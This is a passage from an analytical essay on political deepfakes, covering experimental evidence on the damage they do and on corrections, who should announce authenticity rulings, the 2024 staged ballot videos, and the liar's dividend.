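Experiments with invented politicians can't show what happens to a politician voters already know. Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber used real ones in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova summarises the results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

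In 2021 the team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times within a week. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigrants. Straight after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its statements point by point. Others read general advice on spotting false news before watching.

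Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell, most of all among people who had supported them. Opponents' opinions were already low and had little room to fall. The fact-checks made viewers believe the videos even less but did not restore their opinions of the politicians. The general advice had almost no effect.

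By the final survey, five days after the first, most of the damage had faded, and the fact-check had not contributed to this. That is reassuring for a candidate targeted by a fake a month before the vote. But the invented phone call appears 48 hours before the polls open, so much of the damage might remain when people vote.

The fakes had small visual glitches, voice actors imitating the politicians, and speeches that were wildly out of character. Most viewers already doubted the videos, so the fact-checks had little false belief to correct, which may explain why they repaired none of the damage. The harm presumably came from something else, such as the unpleasant experience of watching a favourite politician defend a riot.

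A convincing fake probably does harm in two ways. Some viewers think less of the candidate because they believe she said the words, and a ruling can reduce that harm. Others think less of her because the clip has linked her with something ugly, and a ruling may change their view very little. This would explain why the warning about Carter's video worked fairly well and the fact-check of Pelosi's repaired nothing, if viewers found Carter's plausible and Pelosi's implausible. No experiment has tested this explanation directly by varying how convincing a fake is and then correcting it.

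### Evidence that corrections can work

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), a study of 2,085 participants, had a more hopeful result. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage from fake videos and in some cases eliminated it. The videos implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal, and they damaged people's attitudes, emotions and intention to vote for the politician. Cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes, while text-only fakes did no such harm.

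Dan's finding contradicts the Pelosi and Buma result on whether a correction can repair a reputation, which matters most to a ruling body. Both experiments used fact-checks in a journalistic format. The scandals may have been easier to believe than a speech in praise of rioters, which would fit the explanation above. The pessimistic studies do not show that officials can never repair a reputation.

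Fact-checks of ordinary political falsehoods have had mixed results. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments in the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign and questioned the same people more than once. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and this effect lasted but shrank with time. They barely changed attitudes. *Correcting campaign misinformation* found that a fact-check of a real claim from the 2017 British general election campaign corrected people's beliefs only in the short term.

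Voters can therefore forget a ruling, just as a fake's effect on them can fade. A body that rules three weeks before the vote has reason to repeat its finding in the last days, preferably without playing the clip again. In the Pelosi experiment, a second viewing increased the damage among the American participants without making the video more believable.

### From experiments to rulings

Clark and Lewandowsky, and Spearing and colleagues, warned participants before showing them the video. Some people likewise hear an official ruling before they see the clip. For them, the ruling is a form of prebunking, which means giving people accurate information before they meet a false claim. But a fast-spreading clip may reach half of its audience within three hours, so the results for warnings apply mainly to people who see the clip late, after a fast ruling.

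For everyone else, the fact-checks that followed the Pelosi and Buma videos are a better guide. Some evidence also suggests that a late label can change how people judge a recording. In an experiment published in 2023, Hameleers and Marquart called a genuine video message misinformation or disinformation. The false accusation lowered the video's credibility for three days, and it also worked after a delay. It didn't change viewers' policy preferences, so people again revised their opinion of the recording more readily than their opinion of its subject.

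Most of the experiments on warnings used fictional figures, about whom participants knew only what the researchers told them. Voters know far more about a party leader, and Spearing and colleagues expect warnings to work better when a clip contradicts what a well-known person has said before. Fakes can still harm well-known politicians, as they did Pelosi and Buma. Most voters have never heard a town council candidate speak, so such a candidate is closer to John Carter than to Pelosi, and the bribery experiments are more relevant to local elections than to national ones.

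The researchers also showed participants the warning directly. Spearing and colleagues kept theirs on screen for at least five seconds, but a voter may scroll past a ruling or never receive it. None of these experiments used an election body's finding. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning appeared to come from a social media platform, and they suggest that future studies compare platforms, fact-checkers, police and governments as sources.

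With those reservations, the experiments give a range for the last two links in the chain. In the earlier example, a clip turned 100 voters against the candidate, and 60 of them heard the ruling before they voted. If the ruling works like the fact-checks for Pelosi and Buma, it wins back none of the 60. If it works like the specific warning in the bribery experiment, which removed 52% of the increase in people who blamed Carter, it wins back about 31. If it works like Dan's most effective fact-checks, it wins back all 60. The example's estimate of 21 is below the middle of this range. Counting a better opinion of the candidate as a regained vote is generous, and these figures leave out voters who return on their own.

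### Which fakes a ruling repairs best

The damage from false voting instructions should be the easiest to undo. Someone who heard that polling had moved to Thursday needs only the right date, which the ruling contains. That date fully replaces the false one, leaving no gap in the voter's understanding, and no candidate's reputation is involved. A false report that a candidate has withdrawn is nearly as easy to correct, because "she is still on the ballot" is all her supporters need to know. None of the experiments above tested voting instructions, so this is an inference from the research on mental models.

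Smears are harder to undo, especially when the ruling can't replace the false account with a true one. When investigators have found the source footage, they can show voters what really happened. For example, the fact-checkers who examined the drug video of Puma Shen could show the original clip, in which the man breathing out smoke was somebody else. Likewise, a ruling on an altered speech can quote what the politician actually said.

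The invented phone call probably has no original recording. The police may be able to say only that a program generated the voice and that the phone company has no record of the call. If they know who made the clip and why, they can at least explain where it came from. Spearing and colleagues propose testing whether warnings work better when they explain the forger's possible motive or how somebody detected the fake. Until someone tests this, it seems sensible to include such details only if they are well established.

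A ruling that the call is fake also cannot establish that the candidate never bought votes. It removes one piece of evidence and leaves voters with whatever they believed before. If local newspapers had already reported rumours of vote-buying, a voter can accept the ruling and still suspect the candidate. Officials shouldn't try to settle whether the candidate bought votes in the same announcement, since they have examined only the recording.

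A ruling may undo the least damage when the deepfake is sexual. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an experiment in which 1,904 Americans saw images of a fictitious politician in a mock social media feed. Explicit images lowered participants' ratings of the politician's trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and their intention to vote for the politician. The damage was greater for male politicians than for female ones. If it comes mostly from having seen the picture, telling people that the picture is fake will undo little of it, and an announcement may send others looking for the image. In that case, a quick takedown would help more than a public finding. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend something similar for harmful deepfakes in general, because labels alone left much of the damage in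 place.

*Beliefs Don't Always Persevere* (Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, 2013) reports three experiments in which people who learned that a favourable story about a politician was false punished the politician for it. A candidate who had nothing to do with a fabricated celebrity endorsement could therefore lose support when officials expose it. If investigators have found no sign that her campaign made the fake, the ruling should say so.

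## Choosing who announces the ruling

The election commission, the police, a judge, a fact-checking organisation or even the candidate's rival could announce that the invented phone call is fake. None of the deepfake experiments compared announcers, so they can't show whether an official source persuades more people. Studies that compared announcers for other kinds of false claims suggest that official status adds little by itself, although an announcer persuades fewer of the people who distrust it.

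### Official facts and unexpected allies

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments on false claims of election fraud in the United States and Brazil, none of which involved a deepfake. The researchers compared responses from people speaking against the interest of their own political side with a form of prebunking in which an official body explained how it protects elections.

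In the first experiment, researchers surveyed 3,772 Americans in the three weeks before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read articles about Republican judges, governors and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claim that fraud cost him the 2020 election. Another read material from the "Rumor vs. Reality" page of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), then the leading federal agency for election security. This material covered topics such as drop boxes and voter rolls, and warned that politically motivated groups were misleading voters. A control group read about cooking sauces and hiking.

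The second experiment had 2,949 participants in Brazil in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. The unexpected allies included Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a senator who had affirmed the election result. The prebunking material came from the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections, so of these studies, this one comes closest to testing an election body's own words.

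| Share of participants | Control | Allies speaking against interest | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| US Republicans: Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Brazil, the third warmest towards Bolsonaro: confident in the 2022 election | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
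| Brazil: believe false statements about elections | 29.4% | 27.3% | 23.6% |

Both methods worked, often best among the people most inclined to believe in fraud. In the American experiment, neither was clearly better. The allies did more to persuade people that Biden had won, while prebunking did more to reduce belief in widespread fraud. In Brazil, prebunking had the larger effect on four of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud, and better helped people tell true statements from false ones.

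The team questioned the American participants again in December and January. The effects of the allies' statements were no longer detectable, apart from one on confidence in the 2022 count that had not appeared at first. Prebunking still reduced belief in fraud in December. This is weak evidence that prebunking lasts longer, because only 77% of participants answered in December and 54% in January, and none of the later estimates differed measurably from the original ones. The team did no follow-up in Brazil.

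The third experiment, on the 2,030 Americans who were still taking part in January 2023, tested whether the warning about misleading groups was necessary. Belief in false statements was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% among people who read the facts with the warning and 10.6% among those who read the facts alone. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%. Confidence in the 2022 count hardly differed between groups, since about 87% of each group already had it. An election body can probably leave out the warning and give only the facts.

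Outside experts doubt that the effects would be as large in a real campaign. Participants had to stay on each article for ten seconds and answer a question about it. In Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook praised the experiments, but Nathan Walter, who studies communication, asked whether one message could offset steady exposure to misinformation. Stephan Lewandowsky, who co-authored the bribery-video experiments, objected that the US federal government no longer acted in good faith to protect elections. The Trump administration had already deleted the CISA page that the researchers used.

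The design also does not establish whether official status helped. The allies' statements and the prebunking articles differed in both speaker and content, and either difference could explain the results.

### The same correction under different names

Other researchers have varied only the named source of a correction. *Correcting campaign misinformation*, the study of the 2017 British campaign, reports an experiment with 1,841 people about a claim that migrants from the European Union had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. Some participants read a fact-check that compared the cost of migration with larger costs, such as new treatments and rising wages. The researchers attributed it to an independent fact-checking organisation, the left-leaning Guardian or the right-leaning Daily Telegraph.

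On a five-point scale of belief, the fact-check moved people towards the truth by 0.19 points under the independent organisation's name, 0.28 under the Guardian's and 0.30 under the Telegraph's. The differences between the three could be due to chance. However, people who had voted to leave the European Union resisted the correction when it came from the Guardian, but accepted it from the other two. About 16 days later, all three effects had disappeared.

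*When are Fact-Checks Effective?* (van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, run in 16 European countries in 2022. About 1,000 people in each country read an article in which a radical-right party falsely claimed that asylum requests had soared in 2020. A fact-check using official European statistics then lowered belief in the claim by 1.29 points on a five-point scale. Its publisher was either the country's public broadcaster, which was the closest to an official body in this experiment, or a fictional independent organisation called EuroFacts. Belief differed between the two by an average of 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

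That average hides a small but real effect of trust. For each extra point of trust in the broadcaster, on a scale from 0 to 10, its fact-check gained about 0.03 points over the independent one. The difference between no trust and complete trust is about 0.3 points, or nearly a quarter of the fact-check's whole effect. EuroFacts worked better for people who rated their trust below five, and the broadcaster worked better for those who trusted it more, so the two differences roughly cancelled out in the average.

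People may even accept a correction from an openly partisan source. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) showed 216 Americans false headlines with warnings from a "Blue" (liberal) or "Red" (conservative) fact-checker. Both kinds of warning reduced belief in the headlines, and neither made anyone believe them more strongly. Among conservatives, the liberal fact-checker worked particularly well against false headlines that favoured liberals. The experiment was small, and the researchers found no matching effect among liberals.

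Earlier findings on such unlikely sources are mixed. According to Lee and colleagues, Berinsky found in 2015 that these sources were better at countering political rumours, but Swire and colleagues found in 2017 that it made little difference whether Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website corrected Trump's statements.

Two explanations could reconcile most of these findings. The first is that the corrections gave reasons. Readers who are given asylum statistics can weigh them without knowing much about the publisher, so its name matters mainly to people who already dislike it. A deepfake ruling may not give voters reasons they can weigh. The announcer's reputation should matter little if fact-checkers can show the source footage, but more if the ruling rests on a laboratory's software, because voters then have to take the result on trust. No one has tested this prediction on deepfakes.

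The second explanation is that a statement is stronger evidence when its author would rather have said the opposite. Suppose, as before, that the phone call has a 30% chance of being fake. The candidate's own denial barely changes that. But suppose a rival who has seen the evidence would publicly call the clip fake in 20% of cases when it is fake, and in only 1% when it is real. His statement then raises the probability to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an opponent's concession can be worth more than several statements from the candidate's allies. This would also explain why the Republican officials persuaded many Republicans. It would not explain the weak result of 2017, when participants may have thought that some Republicans had their own reasons to contradict Trump.

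### The cost of a mistaken ruling

An announcer can lose trust by being wrong. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, tested the effect of mistakes in corrections by showing 1,004 people in the United States 18 posts, half of them false, on imitations of TikTok, Telegram and X. Some participants saw accurate fact-checks, user-written notes or lists of warning signs beside the false posts. Others saw the same aids with five errors. Three false posts had no correction, and two accurate posts were wrongly corrected.

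Flawless fact-checks and lists of warning signs made people rate false posts as less accurate, but did not significantly reduce their willingness to share them. When these aids contained errors, they had no detectable effect on accuracy ratings, and participants found them less helpful and more annoying.

The result probably exaggerates the danger for a ruling body. Errors affected five of the 18 posts, or 28%, a rate the researchers set high so that participants would see some. Missing three of the nine false posts would also remove a third of the benefit even if nobody's trust had suffered, because those posts would go uncorrected. The rest of the loss may reflect lost trust, but each group had only about 33 people, so the study could have missed a modest remaining benefit.

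A ruling body needs far better accuracy than that, and the standard suggested earlier may not be enough. If a body calls recordings fabricated whenever it is 95% sure, and makes ten such rulings in a campaign, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%. At 99% certainty, it is about 10%. Because the body issues all ten rulings under the same name, an exposed mistake gives voters a reason to doubt the other nine. The body should therefore correct its errors as prominently as it announced them.

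### Two staged videos in 2024

On the afternoon of October 24, 2024, 12 days before the US presidential election, a video began to spread on X. It seemed to show a man opening postal ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, ripping up those for Trump and leaving those for Harris intact. One post collected hundreds of thousands of views within hours, according to NBC News' *Viral video of ripped-up Pennsylvania ballots is fake and Russian-made*.

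Within three hours, county election officials had debunked the fake video of ballots being destroyed, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. The county's district attorney and the local police investigated and announced the same day that the video was "fabricated". The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, followed on Friday night, according to the Rogue Valley Times' *US says Russians made fake video of ballots being destroyed* (2024). That was between 24 and 36 hours after the video began to spread widely. Their joint statement (ODNI, 2024) attributed the video to Russian actors and noted that local officials had already debunked it.

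At the end of October, a second video appeared of a man who said he was a Haitian immigrant talking about voting several times in Georgia. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state and chief election official, called it "obviously fake", RFE/RL reported. The three federal agencies again followed the local correction, attributing the video to Russian influence actors in a statement released by ODNI on November 1, four days before the vote. Press reports establish the order of these announcements better than the time between them. The agencies issued a third joint statement, on Russian and other foreign efforts, on November 4.

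Both videos were cheapfakes. PhillyVoice's *Fake Bucks County mail-in ballot video was made by 'Russian actors'* (2024) describes the Pennsylvania clip as staged, and the Georgia clip also seems to show a person performing for the camera. The federal agencies called both videos "manufactured" and did not attribute either to AI. A county elections office knows what its ballots and envelopes look like, so it could rule on the Pennsylvania video much faster than a laboratory.

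Officials in Bucks County and Georgia told voters that the events shown had not happened, while the federal intelligence agencies told them who was behind the videos. The agencies published no evidence and cited only information available to them and earlier Russian activity. The Washington Times (2024) noted that their statement on the Pennsylvania video did not identify the individuals responsible. A voter who distrusted the agencies could therefore reject the attribution and still accept the county's finding.

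Raffensperger, Georgia's chief election official and a Republican, was also speaking against his political interest, because a video of immigrants voting illegally suited a Republican argument about fraud. The Washington Times reported that some Republicans on X had raised alarm about the Pennsylvania video before the federal warning, so some of the people who most needed a correction were on his political side.

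Nobody knows how many people the rulings persuaded, because view counts don't measure belief and no one surveyed viewers before and after. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* explains that too many things influence voters for researchers to isolate the effect of one foreign operation. The timing, however, suggests that the county's finding could have done more than the federal statement. With the half-lives used earlier, at least half of a clip's views are still to come after three hours, but at most 30% are after 24 hours. The county's finding could reach people as they saw the video, while the federal statement mostly had to reach them later through the news.

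### Who was left to rule in 2026

By the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, the Trump administration had dismantled much of the system behind the joint statements. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to disband its Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put its staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave (NPR, 2025). ODNI scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign disinformation, and moved many of its duties to other offices, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

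The federal government also cut back on sharing information with the states and the public. In 2024 CISA ran a war room and updated reporters every few hours on problems around the country, but by November 2025 it had dropped its Election Day situation room, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). On the eve of the 2026 vote, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the agency would be "largely absent". Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reported in April that the Justice Department had also closed a command post at FBI headquarters and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings.

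Some capacity remained. CISA held a security call with state officials in August, although it had lost about a third of its workforce, according to *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* (Landers, 2026). CNN reported that ODNI still led work on foreign threats to the election and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had appointed an election lead to support it. But in April the NSA's director had told senators he did not know whether the agency's joint task force with the military's Cyber Command had been set up again, according to Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support 'destroyed' ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026).

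The federal agencies had also lost the trust of some of the people who used to pass on their findings. In OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), Matt Crane, who represents Colorado's county clerks, said he could not in good conscience advise his counties to work with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. He said its head of election work had spread misinformation about elections. The Carey experiment showed that Republicans could learn from a Democratic administration's security agency in 2022. It is not known whether Democrats would have believed the same agency in 2026.

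The corrections around Election Day therefore came from many places. A post on November 3 claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, and users reposted it nearly 10,000 times. The FBI told a reporter that it had carried out no such raid. The post's pictures showed an FBI vehicle from Atlanta and ballots from San Francisco, according to China National Radio's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), which relayed American reports. Another post claimed that a man who had died in 2010 was still on the voter roll in Harris County, which includes Houston. Fact-checkers found a living voter with the same name in the county's records.

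Fulton County officials in Georgia said they had not sent texts telling voters their polling place had changed. When a ballot scanner failed in Westchester County, New York, rumours spread that Democrats or their allies were suppressing Republican votes. The local Republican congressman, who was seeking re-election, said there had been "no shenanigans", according to the Associated Press' *US Midterm Polls* (2026). Like Raffensperger, he was rejecting a rumour that his own side was spreading.

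Private groups took on the explanatory work that CISA's page had done. In October the Brennan Center published *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper 2026), a guide to false claims that voters were likely to meet. 50501 Vets Election Watch, a volunteer group, ran a daily page called *Rumor Control* that rated rumours from true to false and linked to the evidence. The group calls itself nonpartisan, but it shares its name with a protest movement against Trump, which is likely to put off many of the Republicans it would need to convince.

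Voters could still learn that a claim was false, often from the county concerned, but it had become harder to establish whether a foreign government was behind it. In NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, one official said states could not buy intelligence briefings at a store. If a country relies on one security agency to announce rulings, it can lose the whole system when a government changes its priorities. Local election offices are harder to close.

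### Comparing the announcers

| Announcer | What it can establish best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Election body | Candidates, ballots, dates and polling places | Seldom able to examine a voice itself |
| Police laboratory | Signs of synthesis, phone and account records | Voters may not be able to check its methods |
| Security agency | Foreign origin of a fake | Often keeps its evidence secret |
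| Court | A finding after hearing both sides | Usually needs somebody to bring a case |
| Independent fact-checkers | Source footage and public records | No access to private records |
| Rival candidate | That the evidence convinced an opponent | Little reason to speak, and no special knowledge |

The election body is best placed to announce rulings on false voting instructions and fake reports that a candidate has withdrawn. For a recording of a candidate's words, it can publish the police laboratory's finding, but it should name the laboratory and explain the evidence. Security agencies are better reserved for identifying who is behind a fake, because their involvement suggests a matter of national security, which may be out of proportion to a clip about a council candidate.

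Courts have the advantage of giving reasons and hearing both sides. Republican judges who rejected Trump's lawsuits were among the unexpected allies in the US experiment. Courts are usually slow, but the Buenos Aires tribunal's overnight order shows that a court can act quickly if its judges are on call.

Fact-checkers may be the best choice where voters distrust the government, as long as they can publish something anyone can verify. But even independent fact-checkers face partisan distrust. Carey and colleagues note that most Republicans consider fact-checkers unfair, and Lee and colleagues report that Meta stopped using them in the United States in 2025, after citing political bias.

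A ruling announced by the target's rival could be the most persuasive, but it is the hardest to obtain. Campaigns themselves make synthetic videos of their opponents. Before the 2026 vote, the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, released an AI-generated advertisement in which Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, seemed to joke about avoiding the subject of affordability. China National Radio reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted more than 220 videos with AI-generated content in that election cycle. Before the campaign, an election body could ask every party to promise to repeat its rulings, even when the fake hurts an opponent. The parties wouldn't yet know whom the first fake would target, so none would be giving up a known advantage.

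Announcing a ruling jointly makes sense if the signatories appeal to different people. In the earlier example, 42 of the 60 voters who hear the ruling believe it, and half of those return to the candidate. If the police also sign and three of the 18 doubters trust them, the candidate gains another one or two votes at the same rate of return. If the rival's party signs instead and nine of the doubters trust it, she gains four or five. A second official body adds little if the same people distrust both.

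Joint statements also take time to agree. If waiting for the rival's party reduced the number who hear the ruling from 60 to 45, the candidate would recover about 19 votes even if 85% of those 45 believed it, compared with 21 from a prompt ruling by one body. In Pennsylvania, the county avoided this delay by ruling first, and the federal agencies added what they knew the next day. For the phone call, the election commission could publish the police finding as soon as it is sound and then invite the parties to endorse it. If the rival's party declines, the commission should not criticise the refusal, because that would draw it into the campaign.

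## When a politician calls a real recording fake

Suppose the candidate in the invented phone call really did admit to buying votes, and the other person on the line recorded her. If she tells reporters that the clip is a deepfake and wins back some of the voters who heard it, her gain is called a liar's dividend. An official authenticity ruling could remove that gain or add to it, depending on how good the ruling is.

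### Two ways a false denial can pay

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, distinguish two ways a false denial can help a politician. One is to create doubt about evidence in general, which they call informational uncertainty. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. He did not have to refute any particular picture. A voter who wants to get the facts right but can't tell which pictures to trust may decide not to hold them against the government.

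The other way is to rally supporters against an enemy, which the researchers call oppositional rallying. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as phony, although experts had confirmed they were real. He accused his opponents of releasing the tapes to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King Day. That accusation gives a supporter who hates hearing her mayor talk like that a reason to stand by him, even if she isn't sure the tapes are fake.

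The researchers expected doubt to work best on independents and rallying to work best on the politician's own party. They also thought that attacking the other side might lose the politician support there.

### Five experiments in the United States

Schiff and his co-authors tested these ideas on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either watched a real video clip of about ten seconds or read its transcript. In each clip, one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark.

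Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician argued that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed opponents. A control group read no reply. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much support a false denial gained compared with silence, in standard deviations.

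| Evidence and type of denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, creating doubt | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, rallying supporters | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, creating doubt | no detectable gain | no detectable gain |
| Video, rallying supporters | no detectable gain | 0.14 |

Both kinds of denial worked against text. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of the people who read only a transcript said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Neither tactic worked only on its expected audience. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party, without the predicted backlash. The gains among opponents probably matter less at the polls, because they were mostly shifts from strongly refusing support to merely refusing it.

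The experiments had mixed results on whether denials changed what people believed. In the last one, 44% of the control group thought the politician had really made the remark, compared with 36% after a denial that created doubt and 35% after one that rallied supporters. Earlier experiments found no change, but participants were asked whether "the story" was true and may not have known whether that meant the scandal or the politician's reply.

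In an experiment with 2,996 people who read transcripts, a false denial that created doubt by claiming misinformation also earned politicians 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. A plain denial that didn't mention misinformation did not do measurably better than an apology, but it did not do measurably worse than the claim of misinformation either. Schiff and colleagues therefore could not show that talk of fake news makes a lie more effective than it would have been in the past.

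In another experiment, some participants read a denial followed by a fact-check that rejected it, and the politician's gain disappeared. Williamson's summary for policymakers, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, concludes that fact-checking effectively eliminated the dividend. That conclusion is too strong, because the denial had gained the politician only 0.08 standard deviations, which was barely detectable and left the fact-check little to remove. The fact-check also came immediately after the denial, and an official ruling could seldom come that quickly.

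Schiff and colleagues suggest that the denials were less effective against video because people think it is harder to fake than text. They also note that a politician disputing a text only had to call the story false, whereas one disputing a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe. Both reasons have weakened. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments, and the second ended just before tools for making convincing fakes became widely available.

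### A German experiment with video

A later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a liar's dividend for video too. At the beginning of 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people recruited in Germany, 63% of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician whose speech was slurred. The politicians were Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

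| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Deepfake claim | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that Phelan's video was manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that Comey's video was manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by about one standard deviation. This effect is roughly ten times the claim's advantage over an apology in the American text experiment, but the two studies measured different opinions.

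The lie could work by leaving people unsure, without convincing them. The average viewer of Comey's video ended up unsure whether it had been manipulated, since 4 on the scale meant "undecided". Viewers of Phelan's video were undecided even when he had supposedly apologised for it, which suggests they distrusted the clip from the start or paid little attention to his statement.

The researchers also estimated how much of the lie's benefit came from viewers' belief that the video was manipulated. That belief accounted for about 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, or one sixth. The researchers measured belief crudely, with a single question, so the true share may be larger. Still, much of the difference probably came from the apology, in which the politician admitted having been drunk at work.

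### Why the studies disagree about video

The American video experiments compared a denial with silence, while the German one compared it with an apology. If apologising lowers a politician's ratings, lying will look better by comparison. This difference in comparisons cannot be the whole explanation, because in the American text experiments a denial that created doubt gained less over an apology (0.10) than over silence (0.17 on average). The type of scandal may explain the rest. An apology for an offensive remark can earn some credit, while an apology for drunkenness confirms a failing that bears directly on a question about leadership.

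Slurred speech is also easier to blame on manipulation than a clearly spoken insult, because slowing down a video can make the speaker sound slurred.

Grohmann and colleagues emphasise familiarity. Respondents in the American studies found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have met before. The German participants had never seen the politician before. They also had no party to defend and could not vote for either politician, so the experiment tested only the tactic of creating doubt. The German experiment also took place more than a year after the last American one, when viewers had more reason to suspect any video.

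The German study had 182 participants, while the video experiments had 3,467 Americans, so the German study deserves less weight as a measure of the dividend's size. However, a clip released two days before a vote is closer to the invented phone call in two respects, because the clip is new to everybody and voters now know about deepfakes. An experiment that gave voters the same clips and compared silence, a plain denial, an apology and a deepfake claim would settle most of the disagreement.

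Neither study tested audio alone, although many real disputes are about audio. Shirin Anlen of the human rights organisation Witness told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that audio fakes appear to be the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. That should make a false denial more plausible for a recorded phone call than for a video.

### Two clips from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) leader in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings. He said the voice belonged to Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, finance minister in the state government run by the rival DMK. In the first, a poor-quality 26-second clip, the speaker seems to accuse DMK members of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the second, a much clearer 56-second clip, he seems to disparage the DMK and praise the BJP.

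Thiaga Rajan denied that either clip was authentic. He used both tactics that Schiff and colleagues describe, citing AI-generated songs in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd to show how easy it is to fake a voice, and accusing the BJP of using fabricated audio to disrupt the government's work. The Hindu reported his statement that technical analysis of the first clip "clearly shows it is not authentic". After the second clip he blamed a "blackmail gang", according to South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023).

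Journalists then had the clips tested. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) gives the results of three independent analyses, which Witness arranged through a programme that connects reporters with forensic experts.

| Examiner | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
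| University of Naples Federico II | Began like his voice, then differed more, possibly because of noise | Authentic |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

Thiaga Rajan's denial of the second clip was probably false, and nobody seems to know whether the first is real. His doubts about the first clip, which was noisy, were reasonable, but they also made it easier for him to dismiss the second, which was clear. An official examiner would have needed to rule on each clip separately and say prominently that the rulings were separate.

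The examiners called the second clip authentic partly because of the limits of software in 2023. DeepMedia's chief executive argued that no text-to-speech system at the time could easily produce English with that southern Indian accent so faithfully. That argument stops holding as generators improve. The Naples team's method, which compared the clips with 50 minutes of Thiaga Rajan's public speeches, stays useful for longer, but a good enough voice clone would pass that test too.

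Rest of World's account mentions no finding by the police, a court or an election body. Voters who heard the denials in April had to wait for the magazine's tests. Even an official finding that both clips were genuine would not have shown that the politician's colleagues were corrupt.

### The Kabir video in West Bengal

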